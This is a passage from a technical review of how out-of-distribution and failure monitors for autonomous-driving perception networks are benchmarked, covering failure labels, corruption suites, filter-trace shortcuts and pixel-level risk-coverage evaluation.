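- ThirdEye builds its score from attention maps, which show the parts of the image that most influenced the network.

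Grewal and colleagues looked for an alarm in windows one, two and three seconds before each failure, and took the highest score in each window. Earlier work had found that three seconds was enough to avoid a failure at 30 mph. They summarised the results with an F3 score, which combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ but gives recall much more weight:

$$F_3 = \frac{10PR}{9P+R}.$$

These are the average F3 scores over the three windows, in per cent:

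| Monitor | Extreme weather | Moderate weather | Faulty networks in sunshine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 50 | 100 | 90 | 93 |
| Ensemble of 5 | 87 | 89 | 93 |
| SelfOracle | 92 | 76 | 57 |
| Monte Carlo dropout, 32 runs | 71 | 67 | 90 |
| ThirdEye | 66 | 47 | 84 |

SelfOracle beat the small ensemble in extreme weather but came last when the networks were faulty. This makes sense because it uses only the camera image, and a sunny road looks the same whichever network is steering. It still caught 82% of these failures one second ahead and 41% three seconds ahead. The rate is probably higher at one second because the car has drifted by then, so the image shows the road from an unfamiliar angle.

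The choice of F3 also affects the ranking. On the faulty networks, ThirdEye caught 95% of failures, but fewer than half of its alarms were correct. With precision and recall weighted equally, ThirdEye and SelfOracle would both score about 60%.

Two details make the ensemble's lead harder to interpret. The researchers trained new, healthy copies of DAVE-II for the ensemble after the drives had been recorded. Disagreement among these copies seems to show how healthy networks would react to the recorded images, so it may reveal little about the internal state of the faulty network that was driving. The paper also describes false alarms inconsistently, taking them from normal sunny drives in one place and measuring precision in anomalous conditions in another. If the false alarms came only from sunny drives, a perfect weather detector would score 100% on both weather sets, because alarms during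 harmless bad weather would never count as false.

The change of window matters too. In the 2019 study, the VAE predicted 55% of DAVE-II's failures at the stricter setting. In the 2024 study, SelfOracle's recall in extreme weather averaged 95% at the same nominal setting. The two studies differ in other ways, but predicting a crash one to three seconds ahead is easier than predicting it at least four seconds ahead, and Grewal and colleagues say that their new windows changed the older monitors' scores.

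Both studies now matter more for their method than for their numbers, which come from small steering networks that only had to stay on a track. Later work has borrowed parts of the method without repeating the experiment. Naziri and Stocco (2025), in *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, forecast where a vehicle in CARLA is heading to find near misses, then vary those scenes until the vehicle fails. They found 38% more failures than with an existing failure predictor, but their method is meant for testing before release. *EvoEye* (2026) predicts safety violations while a vehicle drives, using Baidu's complete Apollo driving system in CARLA. One of its baselines is a reconstruction monitor modelled on SelfOracle, but it reads messages between Apollo's software modules instead of camera images, so its results can't be used to check the 2019 figures.

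### Infractions and uncertainty in CARNOVEL

CARNOVEL, a benchmark built on CARLA, also uses failures, but the shift is in the road layout. Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020) introduced it in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?* They trained planners, networks that choose a path for the car, in one CARLA town, then tested them on roundabouts, hills and turns that were not right angles, none of which appeared in training.

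Failure rates varied widely within this supposedly shifted set. One existing planner, DIM, completed 74% of its trials on unusual turns without an infraction (an accident or a broken traffic rule), but only 20% on roundabouts. A benchmark that labelled frames by road layout would label frames from both as positive.

The benchmark's detection score is the correlation between infractions and the planner's uncertainty, using windows of four seconds. Filos and colleagues measured uncertainty with an ensemble. Each member $\theta$ rates how likely an expert driver would be to choose the path $y$ in scene $x$, and the uncertainty is the variance of these ratings:

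$$u(y) = \mathrm{Var}_{\theta}\left[\log q(y \mid x; \theta)\right].$$

For each method, the test used 50 scenes that led to a crash and examined the uncertainty four seconds before it. The ensemble's variance gave useful warning, but DIM's single rating of its own path did not. However, each method was judged on its own crashes, so the two were tested on different scenes. The planners also used laser scans, so the result may not apply to a camera monitor.

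The correlation between uncertainty and infractions needs no alarm threshold, but unlike AUROC it depends on how common infractions are. Suppose uncertainty is normally distributed with the same spread before infractions and at other times, but its mean is two standard deviations higher before infractions. The correlation is then 0.71 if half the time windows precede an infraction and 0.20 if one in a hundred does, while the AUROC is about 0.92 in both cases. Correlations from two benchmarks are therefore hard to compare unless their failure rates are similar.

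### Safety gained, hazard left and availability lost

Neither a correlation nor an F3 score shows what happens once the monitor intervenes. Guérin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, proposed three measures that do. They start from two totals for each input $x$. The safety return $R^S$ adds up how safe the vehicle's later states are, and the mission return $R^M$ adds up its progress towards its goal. With $f$ for the network, $m$ for the monitor and $f^*$ for a perfect network, the measures over $n$ test inputs are

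$$\text{Safety Gain} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[R^S_{(f,m)}(x_i) - R^S_f(x_i)\right],$$

$$\text{Residual Hazard} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[R^S_{f^*}(x_i) - R^S_{(f,m)}(x_i)\right],$$

$$\text{Availability Cost} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[R^M_f(x_i) - R^M_{(f,m)}(x_i)\right].$$

Safety Gain is the hazard the monitor removes, and Residual Hazard is what remains. They add up to the hazard of driving without a monitor. Availability Cost is the progress the vehicle loses because of the monitor.

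In a simple scheme, the safety return is 0 when the monitor misses a dangerous input and 1 otherwise, and the mission return is 0 when the monitor rejects a safe input and 1 otherwise. The results then depend heavily on which inputs count as dangerous, as the example of fog shows.

Suppose a test has 1,000 windows: 500 in clear weather, 450 in light fog and 50 in dense fog. The network drives safely in clear weather and light fog, but the car leaves the road after 40 of the dense-fog windows. Monitor A flags all the fog windows and no others, while Monitor B flags only the dense-fog windows.

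| | Monitor A (all fog) | Monitor B (dense fog only) |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC with weather labels | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| AUROC with failure labels | 0.76 | 0.99 |
| Share of alarms followed by failure | 8% | 80% |
| Safety Gain | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Residual Hazard | 0 | 0 |
| Availability Cost | 0.46 | 0.01 |

Monitor A detects fog perfectly, but 460 of its 500 alarms interrupt a car that was driving safely. Monitor B misses 90% of the fog but catches every failure. Monitor A therefore ranks above B when the labels record weather, but below it when they record failures.

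In practice, even labels based on the network's errors can give too favourable a picture. Guérin and colleagues showed this with a CARLA scene in which a pedestrian steps out from between parked cars. An object detector looks for pedestrians, and the car brakes if one is in its path. The monitor checks the image's contrast and looks for detections that appear implausibly from one frame to the next. If it finds a problem, it stops the car. The researchers ran 53 simulations with image faults such as smoke, sun flare and noise, and scored the monitor in two ways:

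| What counts as dangerous | Safety Gain | Residual Hazard | Availability Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| An error by the detector | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| A collision with the pedestrian | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

The monitor removes three quarters of the hazard with little downside when hazard is measured by detector errors. But it prevents only about four of eight collisions, and the car loses 80% of its driving time. The loss is so large because one false alarm ends the drive. False alarms occur in 6.5% of frames, so if they were independent, the first would come after about 15 frames on average, in simulations that lasted 220 frames. The results also assume that the car can stop instantly, so a real car might avoid fewer collisions.

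Two later papers also focus on errors but judge each image separately. Dario and colleagues apply the three measures to runway detection. They argue that any monitor that uses a network's internal layers or output should be scored against whether the network's prediction was correct, even if its designers called it an out-of-distribution detector. In their simplified version, Safety Gain is the proportion of dangerous images that the monitor filters out. An image is dangerous if the detector misses a runway or reports a false one, and a detection counts as correct only if its box overlaps the true one with an IoU of at least 0.7. Scoring images this way is practical for a large set, but it can't show whether an aircraft would have landed safely with a slightly misplaced box, or how often false alarms would interrupt a landing.

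Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues (2024) similarly state in *Gaussian-Based and Outside-the-Box Runtime Monitoring Join Forces* that a monitor should not flag shifted inputs that the network handles correctly. However, their test doesn't measure this, because they removed such images from the evaluation instead of counting them as negatives. In the fog example, this would remove the 450 light-fog windows, so flagging them would not lower Monitor A's score.

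Their results also show why benchmarks should include errors on ordinary images. On German traffic signs, their best monitor caught 97% of the errors on images with altered contrast, but only 50% of the errors on unaltered test images. SelfOracle had the same weakness with faulty networks in sunshine, because a monitor that relies on inputs looking unusual has little evidence of an error when the input looks normal.

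### One network and one controller

The main objection to failure labels is that they tie the result to one network. If a weaker network in the fog example also failed after 400 of the 450 light-fog windows, 88% of Monitor A's alarms would be correct and Monitor B would catch only 9% of the failures, even though neither monitor had changed. Guérin and colleagues accept this limit. They say their measures hold only for a particular network in a particular domain, and they don't think network-independent evaluation is realistic for safety-critical systems.

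Whether an error leads to a failure also depends on the controller and the road. The Udacity cars travelled at up to 30 mph, and a slower car might have stayed on the track with the same steering errors. An error that is harmless on a wide, straight road can be serious on a bridge. The SelfOracle protocol counts a near miss as safe, so an alarm just before one counts as a false alarm, even though a small change in speed could have caused a crash.

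Developers would also have to repeat the drives after each update to the network to keep the failure labels valid. In a closed-loop test, a new network steers the car along a different path and so produces different frames and different failures. Researchers can reuse a set of foggy frames with any network, because whether a frame is foggy doesn't depend on the network.

Failure labels are the better choice for a manufacturer that wants to know whether a monitor protects a particular car, because weather labels can't show that. Weather labels are more practical for researchers who want to compare monitors across many networks, as long as nobody treats the results as a measure of safety. A simulator can supply both kinds of label. The Udacity drives already record the weather setting and every failure, so the same frames could show how well a monitor detects fog and how often the fog led to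 a failure.

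## Corrupted and transformed images

Researchers cannot change the weather in real camera recordings, but they can alter the images afterwards. A corruption suite is a fixed set of these alterations, such as noise, blur and fog, usually applied at several strengths. To test a shift monitor, researchers label the original test frames ID and the altered copies OOD.

### How a corruption suite is made

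Most suites are based on ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich published in 2019 to measure how much accuracy image classifiers lose on corrupted images. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025) lists its 15 standard corruptions: three kinds of noise, four kinds of blur, snow, frost, fog, and changes to brightness, contrast, shape, resolution and JPEG compression. Each comes in five strengths.

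*Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (2019) applied the corruptions to Cityscapes street scenes to create Cityscapes-C. *DriveFlow* (2025), a method for making object detectors more robust, uses two other sets built from recorded drives, KITTI-C with 13 corruptions and nuScenes-C with eight. These suites measure how well a perception network performs on corrupted images, and they become tests for monitors only when someone labels those images OOD.

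To build the *DRIVE-C* suite, Aher (2026) mounted an action camera inside a car in Michigan and chose ten clips of 128 frames, each about 4.3 seconds long. He blurred faces and number plates, then applied 12 corruptions at five strengths to every clip, producing 600 altered clips, each aligned pixel for pixel with its original. The strengths are 0.08, 0.18, 0.35, 0.55 and 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the lowest is barely visible.

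Some corruptions need very little mathematics. For Gaussian noise, the program adds a random number $n$ to each pixel value $x$ and cuts off anything outside the permitted range:

$$x' = \text{clip}(x + \sigma n).$$

A larger $\sigma$ gives a stronger corruption. Fog is harder to imitate. It blocks part of the light from the scene and adds light of its own, so a common model mixes the pixel with the colour of the fog, $A$:

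$$x' = t\,x + (1-t)\,A, \qquad t = e^{-\beta d}.$$

Here $d$ is the distance to the object and $\beta$ is the density of the fog. With $\beta = 0.03$ per metre, 74% of the light from a car 10 metres away gets through, but only 5% from a car 100 metres away. A program therefore needs the distance at every pixel to add fog correctly. Foggy Cityscapes, for example, uses estimated distances. A filter without distances adds the same amount of fog to both cars.

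DRIVE-C's 78,080 frames show only ten short stretches of road, three of them at night. Aher divided the clips into development and test halves that each contain all ten scenes, so a monitor tuned on the development half is tested on the same stretches of road.

Benchmark designers also choose whether to count the altered copies as OOD. In one experiment, *Fast Decision Boundary based Out-of-Distribution Detector* (2023) treats mildly corrupted pictures from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, as ID, and the monitor has to find only pictures of other classes. The average AUROC fell from 94.2% with clean ID pictures to 91.9% at corruption strength 1 and 90.9% at strength 2. In *Predictive Uncertainty Quantification for Bird's Eye View Segmentation* (2024), a monitor similarly has to find unknown objects in nuScenes-C frames that are all corrupted. A monitor that raised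 an alarm at every blurred frame would do badly on both tests, even though it would do well on a corruption suite.

Many monitors may behave more like that blur detector than their designers intended. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) removed unnecessary differences in appearance from a test of new classes and found that many modern detectors respond more to changes in appearance than to new content. High scores on corrupted images are therefore weak evidence that a monitor would detect an unfamiliar animal on the road.

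### What the clean copy controls for

An altered frame shows the same scene as its original, as when Kaur and colleagues added weather effects to clear-weather drives. If the monitor scores the altered frame higher, the alteration must be the reason.

The pairs also show how much a corruption changes a monitor's score on the same frame, which AUROC does not measure. Suppose a monitor gives clean frames of an empty road, a suburb and a busy junction scores of 1, 4 and 7, where a higher score means a less normal frame. Fog raises each score by 1, to 2, 5 and 8, so the monitor responds to fog in all three scenes. But AUROC compares every foggy frame with every clean one, including frames from different scenes, and the foggy empty road scores lower than the clear junction. The foggy frame has the higher score in only six of the nine comparisons, which gives an AUROC of 0.67.

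The AUROC is a better guide than the paired result to how the monitor performs on the road, because a vehicle has no clean copy of the current frame to compare with. The paired result helps explain a poor AUROC. In this example, fog reliably changes the monitor's score, but differences between streets change it more. Subtracting a typical score for each kind of street might improve the AUROC. If the paired differences were close to zero, the monitor would need different features.

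### Seventy-nine datasets

In *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning*, Ferreira, Guiochet and colleagues (2021) tested monitors on far more kinds of shift than the monitors' designers had. The classifier was LeNet, a small, old design with about 100,000 parameters. They trained one version on German traffic signs (43 classes) and another on CIFAR-10.

They built 79 test sets covering five kinds of OOD data: new classes, noise, anomalies (images so damaged that they no longer mean anything), distributional shifts such as snow or changed contrast, and adversarial attacks. Most of the sets came from 19 transformations applied at two strengths. For each of these sets, they altered the entire dataset and mixed it with a fifth of the original images, which they had kept out of training. For new classes, they mixed in images from another dataset, such as Belgian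 signs for the German-sign classifier.

They tested one monitor for each part of the network:

- ALOOC reads the input. It learns to rebuild images of each class and flags an image that it rebuilds badly.
- Outside-the-box (OOB) reads a hidden layer. It reduces the activations to two dimensions, draws boxes around the training values, and flags an image that falls outside them.
- ODIN reads the output. It rescales the classifier's confidence and flags an image whose rescaled confidence is low.

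The main metric was the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which uses all four possible outcomes. With $TP$ and $FP$ for true and false positives, and $TN$ and $FN$ for true and false negatives,

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}.$$

It is 1 for a perfect monitor, about 0 for a random one and −1 for one that is always wrong. These are some of the results:

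| Test set | ALOOC (input) | OOB (hidden layer) | ODIN (output) |
|---|---|---|---|
| German signs, heavy snow | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| German signs, heavy fog | −0.28 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| CIFAR-10, heavy snow | −0.01 | 0.00 | 0.14 |
| CIFAR-10, heavy fog | 0.47 | 0.00 | −0.01 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial attack | −0.23 | −0.13 | 0.06 |
| German signs, Belgian signs as OOD | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.03 |

Ferreira and colleagues concluded that, overall, the monitors were no more accurate than a random one. ODIN ranked highest over all the test sets, but a statistical test found no significant difference between the three. Individual results varied. ALOOC detected heavy snow on traffic signs well, with an MCC of 0.81, but did worse than guessing on foggy signs.

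Much of this is due to the thresholds. MCC is computed at one threshold, so a near-zero value can come from a useless score or from a useful score with a bad threshold. A bad threshold also limited the LSTM version of SelfOracle.

Ferreira and colleagues set the thresholds using ID data alone, which is realistic but difficult. ODIN's designers had used OOD examples. For ALOOC, the threshold was each class's average reconstruction error in training. This is a poor limit for normal images because a large share of them, often near half, lie above it. ODIN's threshold of 0.1007 left little room for error, because its rescaling pushes all the confidences in a ten-class problem down towards 0.1, the lowest value the top confidence can take. The researchers acknowledge that using only ID data drastically reduced performance and that other thresholds would have given different results.

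The paper's false positive and false negative rates are harder to interpret, because the two classes seem to be swapped in some tables. On traffic signs, ODIN's false negative rate is 2% for rotation, snow, fog and the adversarial attack, while its false positive rate varies between 85% and 100%. The paper defines OOD images as positive, so false positives should come from the clean images. Those images were the same throughout, so the false positive rate, not the false negative rate, should be steady.

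The precision figures support this suspicion. On snowy CIFAR-10 images, OOB put every image in the positive class with a precision of 14%, so positives must have made up 14% of the images. The paper's recipe gives at least five altered images for each clean one, so 14% is roughly the share of clean images. OOB would then have accepted every image rather than flagging them all. Swapping the classes doesn't affect the MCC, so the comparison with a random monitor still holds. But the paper's explanation that the monitors raise too many false alarms may be wrong for these tests, and missed shifts may have been the larger problem.

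The monitors also worsened performance on ordinary images. On clean traffic signs, the classifier alone had an MCC of 0.96, but discarding every classification that the monitor flagged lowered it to between 0.50 and 0.64. This matters more for a vehicle than the result on any single corruption, because most of its frames are ordinary.

Setting a threshold without OOD examples is difficult for driving networks too, but it can work. SelfOracle also used only normal frames, but it set its threshold in the tail of their scores instead of at the average, and its autoencoders came close to the intended false-alarm rate.

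The scores transfer less well to driving. LeNet labelled small pictures of single objects in random order, whereas a driving network processes wide scenes with many objects, and its monitor can also use previous frames. Ferreira and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test larger networks or a complete system. Their results suggest that monitors that did well in their designers' own tests can fail when someone else chooses the shifts and thresholds.

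### Nine detectors on driving images

The unified benchmark of 2026 is closer to driving. It tests nine detectors from four families on simulated and real driving images, and generates the OOD images automatically with three weather transformations and four adversarial attacks. Distance-based detectors were the most consistent.

Reconstruction-based and distance-based detectors work like the monitors already described. Detectors based on a generative adversarial network (GAN) use two networks trained against each other, one that generates images and one that learns to distinguish them from real ones. Density-based detectors estimate how probable the frame or its features are under a distribution fitted to the training data.

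Distance-based detectors still performed best on both kinds of images, followed closely by density-based ones. The performance of GAN-based and reconstruction-based detectors fluctuated, particularly under attacks and complex alterations. According to the benchmark, this is because distances and densities better capture the structure of the training data.

Part of the distance-based detectors' lead may also come from their inputs rather than from how they measure distance. They usually read features from a network already trained to recognise objects, while an autoencoder usually rebuilds pixels. Separating the two effects would require giving every detector the same features, and the layer they come from can also change the result.

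Adversarial attacks also affect how the detectors rank. An adversarial attack deliberately changes an image, often too slightly for a person to notice, to make a particular network give a wrong answer. Attacks can also be physical. In their 2024 survey, Ferreira and colleagues mention black lines painted on a road so that a network mistakes them for lane markings. A tiny change to the pixels barely affects the reconstruction error of a detector that rebuilds the image, but it must change the attacked network's response to succeed. A detector that uses that network's features therefore has an advantage with these attacks that it would not have with rain.

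Unlike bad weather, an attacker who knows about the monitor can try to deceive it along with the network. A monitor's score on standard attacks is therefore weak evidence of how it would cope with such an attacker. It is also weak evidence of how the monitor would perform in fog, yet the four attacks would contribute 57% of a simple average over the benchmark's seven shifts. A manufacturer choosing a monitor for bad weather should compare results on the three weather transformations alone.

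The benchmark reports AUROC, AUPR, and F1 scores at five thresholds. Computing F1 at several thresholds shows whether a small error in setting the threshold makes the monitor perform much worse.

It also measures inference time, because an accurate monitor may still be too slow to use. In the 2021 tests by Ferreira and colleagues, ALOOC took 0.22 seconds per image on a laptop processor, OOB 0.05 and ODIN 0.025. ALOOC could not keep up with ten frames a second. Each monitor took about 96% of the combined processing time of the monitor and the network it monitored, mainly because that network, LeNet, is tiny. The share would be much smaller with a large driving network, unless the monitor had to run that network again.

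### Detecting the filter instead of the fog

A program that adds fog to an image may also resize the image, round its pixel values or compress the file again. If it does so in the same way every time, a monitor can separate clean from altered frames by the traces of this processing alone. Including a clean copy of each altered frame in the benchmark does not prevent this, because the clean copy lacks those traces.

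A camera typically stores each pixel value as a whole number from 0 to 255. If a program doubles every value to imitate strong light, for example, all the results below 255 are even. A camera pointed at a brighter scene would record odd numbers as well. Checking for missing odd numbers would therefore identify the altered frames perfectly but be useless on a road. A neural network may never learn this particular rule, but it can pick up other regularities in fine detail.

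This kind of shortcut inflated scores in older tests of OOD detection. *CSI* (2020) examined two popular sets of OOD images that other researchers had shrunk to match CIFAR-10, and found that a faulty resizing operation had filled them with artificial noise. A simple measure of image smoothness detected them surprisingly well, but no longer did so once the images were resized properly. *Out of Distribution Detection via Neural Network Anchoring* (2022) varied only the resizing method for one of these sets. Existing detectors had unusually low false positive rates with the crudest method, which copies the nearest pixel.

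Traces that nobody can see may be enough for a network to tell image sets apart. *What Are We Really Measuring?* (2026) shrank images from several web collections, enlarged them again and subtracted the originals, which left only the distortion from resizing. Networks trained on this distortion identified which collection an image came from more accurately than networks trained on the images themselves, with one network's accuracy rising from 84.2% to 88.5%. The images were web photographs, but recorded driving frames also go through resizing and compression before a researcher adds any fog.

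DRIVE-C may contain a trace of this kind. Aher made the altered clips from the clean ones and stores every clip as a compressed MP4 file, so the altered clips, whatever their corruption, have apparently been compressed one more time than their originals.

Whether the trace a corruption filter leaves in an image is a flaw depends on what the corruption represents. *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?* (Viviers, Valiuddin and colleagues, 2024) presents a monitor that deliberately looks for changes in fine detail. It blurs the image slightly to obtain a coarse version $x_L$, subtracts this from the original to obtain the fine detail $x_H$, and estimates the probability $p(x_H \mid x_L)$ of seeing that detail with that coarse image. The coarse image matters because normal sensor noise changes with brightness, so the same grain can be ordinary in one part of an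 image and suspicious in another. Unusual fine detail is the right evidence for a failing sensor, where the noise is the fault itself, but with simulated fog or snow it may only show how the filter works.

Viviers and colleagues warn that resizing alters these fine details. Many driving networks work on downsized images, so a monitor that uses the same images may lose the details needed to detect a shift.

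Researchers can check for the shortcut with little extra work. They can pass the clean frames through the same program with the strength set to zero, so that both groups undergo the same loading, resizing and saving. They can also run a trivial detector, such as the smoothness measure in *CSI*, alongside the real monitor. If the trivial detector does just as well, the test can't show that the monitor recognises anything more than the filter. Finally, they can produce the same effect with two unrelated programs. A monitor that detects one program's rain but misses the other's has probably learned a trace left by the first program. Together, these checks would rule out the simplest explanations for a high score, though they don't make artificial rain realistic.

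### Weak corruptions disappear in the average

Benchmarks often report one score averaged over all strengths, and strong corruptions can make that average look good. *Possibilistic Predictive Uncertainty for Deep Learning* (2026) gives the AUPR at each strength separately, for telling clean CIFAR-10 images from corrupted ones:

| Detector | Strength 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
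| One minus top confidence | 56.4% | 61.9% | 65.9% | 69.9% | 75.0% | 65.8% |
| The paper's method (DAPPr) | 58.8% | 65.2% | 69.8% | 74.3% | 79.7% | 69.6% |

With equal numbers of clean and corrupted images, chance is 50%. The new method's average of 69.6% suggests moderate performance, but at strength 1 it is less than nine points above chance. Both figures are averages over 19 types of corruption, so the method may miss some types almost completely.

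A monitor that misses a weak corruption isn't necessarily faulty. Agnihotri and colleagues use only strength 3, following earlier work that found strength 1 too weak and strength 5 too strong for testing segmentation. The strengths that matter most are those at which the network begins to fail, and they may differ between fog and noise. A benchmark should therefore show the network's error beside the monitor's score at every strength.

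*Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) sorts images into groups by how far their content and appearance have shifted, reports a score for each group, and adds measures of how performance changes from one level of shift to the next.

DRIVE-C shows that the response to corruption strength can vary widely between corruption types. Aher tested a baseline network that predicts a "sensor health" value between 0 and 1, but did not train a monitor to sort frames into ID and OOD. The correct value is set by the type and strength of the corruption, so it does not measure the damage to a perception network. Over all 610 clips, the correlation between the predicted and correct values was only 0.34. It was 0.77 for underexposure and 0.73 for motion blur, but 0.12 for defocus blur, 0.09 for JPEG compression and −0.16 for sensor noise.

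The baseline also rated clips darkened at the weakest and middle strengths as healthier than the originals. Its average prediction was 0.38 for clean clips, 0.43 for low light at the weakest strength and 0.46 at the middle one. The average dropped only at the highest strength, to 0.17, so a benchmark that tested strength 5 alone would have missed this error.

Most suites apply one corruption at a time, while rain on a real road tends to come with poor light and a dirty lens. *SiMOOD* (Ferreira, Guerin et al., 2023) applied 175 perturbations from 15 categories to the camera frames of a car in the CARLA simulator. In one scene, the object detector found a pedestrian under either of two perturbations alone, but combining them could lead to a hazard even at lower strengths. The order of the perturbations also made a difference.

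Fifteen corruptions at five strengths can be combined into 2,625 different pairs, or twice as many if the order counts. Ferreira and colleagues therefore searched for dangerous mixtures with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombines and varies the most promising candidates. They found that corruptions that are harmless alone can become dangerous together, but they tested only one object detector in variations of a single scene, so they could not tell how often this happens.

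## Models trained on Cityscapes and tested on other driving datasets

In cross-dataset transfer, researchers train a network on one driving dataset and test it on another, which a different team recorded with its own car and labelled by its own rules. The test frames are real, so a monitor can't score well by detecting the traces of a filter. But a poor result is hard to explain because the streets, camera and labelling rules all change at once, whereas a fog filter leaves them as they were. Most of the papers on distributional shift that Ferreira and colleagues surveyed in 2024 rely on altered test images instead.

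Cityscapes is a common training set for these tests, partly because networks already trained on it are easy to obtain. Nearly all its images show European city streets in clear daytime weather, according to *Adaptive Semantic Segmentation with a Strategic Curriculum of Proxy Labels* (2018), so a network that uses it is trained on few examples of night, rain or country roads.

### A distance for every pixel

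In *Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets*, Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2024) took three segmentation networks that other researchers had trained on Cityscapes and tested them on three other datasets. The networks were PSPNet and two versions of DeepLab v3+, one built on the large image network ResNet-101 and the other on the smaller MobileNet-v2. All three designs are now old, and the protocol is of more lasting interest than the scores.

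For each pixel, the network outputs a vector $o$ of 19 probabilities, one for each class, such as road or car. The monitor measures how unusual this vector is for the class that the network chose. To fit it, the researchers ran the Cityscapes training images through the network and kept the output vectors of correctly classified pixels, up to a million per class and at most 10,000 of one class from any image. For each class $c$ with $N_c$ such pixels, they computed the average vector and the covariance matrix, which records how the 19 numbers vary together:

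$$\mu_c = \frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{i=1}^{N_c} o_i, \qquad S_c = \frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{i=1}^{N_c}(o_i-\mu_c)(o_i-\mu_c)^T.$$

The novelty score of a new pixel is its Mahalanobis distance from the average of its predicted class:

$$\text{MD}_c(o) = \sqrt{(o-\mu_c)^T S_c^{-1}(o-\mu_c)}.$$

If $o$ were a single number, this would be the number of standard deviations between it and the average. The covariance matrix also accounts for how the entries of $o$ vary together. For example, road pixels near a kerb may often split their probability between "road" and "pavement", so that split lies fairly close to the road average, while a split between "road" and "sky" lies much further away.

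Repeating the calculation requires a workaround, such as leaving out one class, because the 19 class probabilities always add up to 1 and their covariance matrix therefore has no inverse.

The monitor uses only the network's output. *Entropy Maximization and Meta Classification for Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Segmentation* (2020) also computes a Mahalanobis distance for every pixel, but from the activations of the layer before the output.

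### The risk-coverage curve

A pixel-level monitor can reject part of a frame and keep the rest. Henriksson and colleagues measured what this achieves in five steps:

1. Run the network on a frame to get the output vector of every pixel.
2. Compute each pixel's distance from the average of its predicted class.
3. Choose a threshold $\varepsilon$ and accept the pixels whose distance is below it.
4. Compute the risk of the accepted pixels and the coverage, which is the share of labelled pixels that the monitor accepts.
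5. Repeat with other thresholds and plot risk against coverage.

*Soft Dice Confidence* (2024) notes that rejecting more predictions usually lowers the risk but need not. In a small example, the risk is the share of accepted pixels that are wrong. Ten pixels are ranked from the smallest distance to the largest, and the network has misclassified the 6th, 9th and 10th. Accepting all ten gives a risk of 30% at full coverage. Rejecting the last two lowers it to 12.5% at 80% coverage. Rejecting the 7th and 8th as well raises it to 16.7%, because both were correct, and rejecting the 6th brings it down to zero at 50% coverage. Researchers often summarise the risk-coverage curve by the area under it, called AURC, where lower is better.

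Henriksson and colleagues defined risk more harshly, as one minus the IoU of the accepted pixels. If a class has 100 pixels in an image and the network labels 90 of them correctly but also assigns 10 other pixels to the class, the IoU is 90/110 and the risk is 18%, although 90% of the pixels it assigned to that class are correct.

They then assumed two safety requirements, a risk of at most 15% and a coverage of at least 50%. These are examples of how an engineer might use the curve, and they apply to the network alone, not to a complete perception system. The results for DeepLab with ResNet-101 were:

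| Test set | Images | IoU, all pixels | AUC | Coverage at 15% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes validation | 500 | 80.95% | 0.88 | 98.67% |
| KITTI-360 train | 49,004 | 76.10% | 0.80 | 98.31% |
| KITTI-360 validation | 12,276 | 74.73% | 0.79 | 93.48% |
| A2D2 | 41,277 | 68.77% | 0.69 | 42.66% |
| BDD100K, USA | 3,281 | 57.45% | 0.73 | 0.61% |
| BDD100K, Israel | 362 | 57.31% | 0.69 | 0.07% |

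"Train" in the second row is KITTI-360's own name for that part of the dataset. None of the three networks had trained on it.

The AUC here is an AUROC computed over pixels instead of frames. It measures how well the distance separates wrong pixels from correct ones within one dataset, not how well it separates Cityscapes frames from BDD100K frames. If every BDD100K pixel had a larger distance than every Cityscapes pixel, a frame-level AUROC based on average distance would be 1, but the AUC within BDD100K could still be 0.5, which is no better than chance at finding errors.

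The fall in AUC means that the distance becomes less useful for detecting the network's mistakes as they become more common. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) reports a similar pattern for image classifiers. As corruptions of CIFAR-10 images grew stronger, accuracy at a given coverage fell further below what a perfect ranking of the predictions would give.

AUC alone doesn't determine how much of a frame the car can use. The monitor's AUC is lower on A2D2 than on the American part of BDD100K, but its coverage at 15% risk is about 70 times as high. The network made far fewer errors on A2D2, so the monitor had fewer to remove.

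PSPNet had the highest IoU on the Cityscapes validation images, 82.48%, but did poorly on other datasets. On A2D2, it could keep only 0.27% of pixels at 15% risk, compared with 42.66% for DeepLab with ResNet-101. On several datasets, its risk rose as the threshold became stricter, which means the monitor was discarding predictions that were more often correct than the ones it kept.

Pixel coverage is also a weak safety requirement because road, buildings and sky fill most of a street image. A monitor could reject every pedestrian pixel and still reach 50% coverage, and the rejected pixels would no longer count towards the risk. This is worth checking because of a result in *ShadowTransfer* (2026), a benchmark for finding shadows in overhead images. When its networks were tested on a city absent from their training data, the extra risk was concentrated on the shadow pixels, the class they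 were meant to find. Reporting coverage and risk separately for pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles would expose the same problem in driving.

### A new threshold for every image

For each image, Henriksson and colleagues placed 60 thresholds between the smallest and largest distance in that image, then averaged the results at each of the 60 steps over the dataset. They call this method infeasible for online use and present the result as the monitor's best performance. A car would need a threshold chosen before the drive and would have no labels to show which of the 60 steps was right for the current frame.

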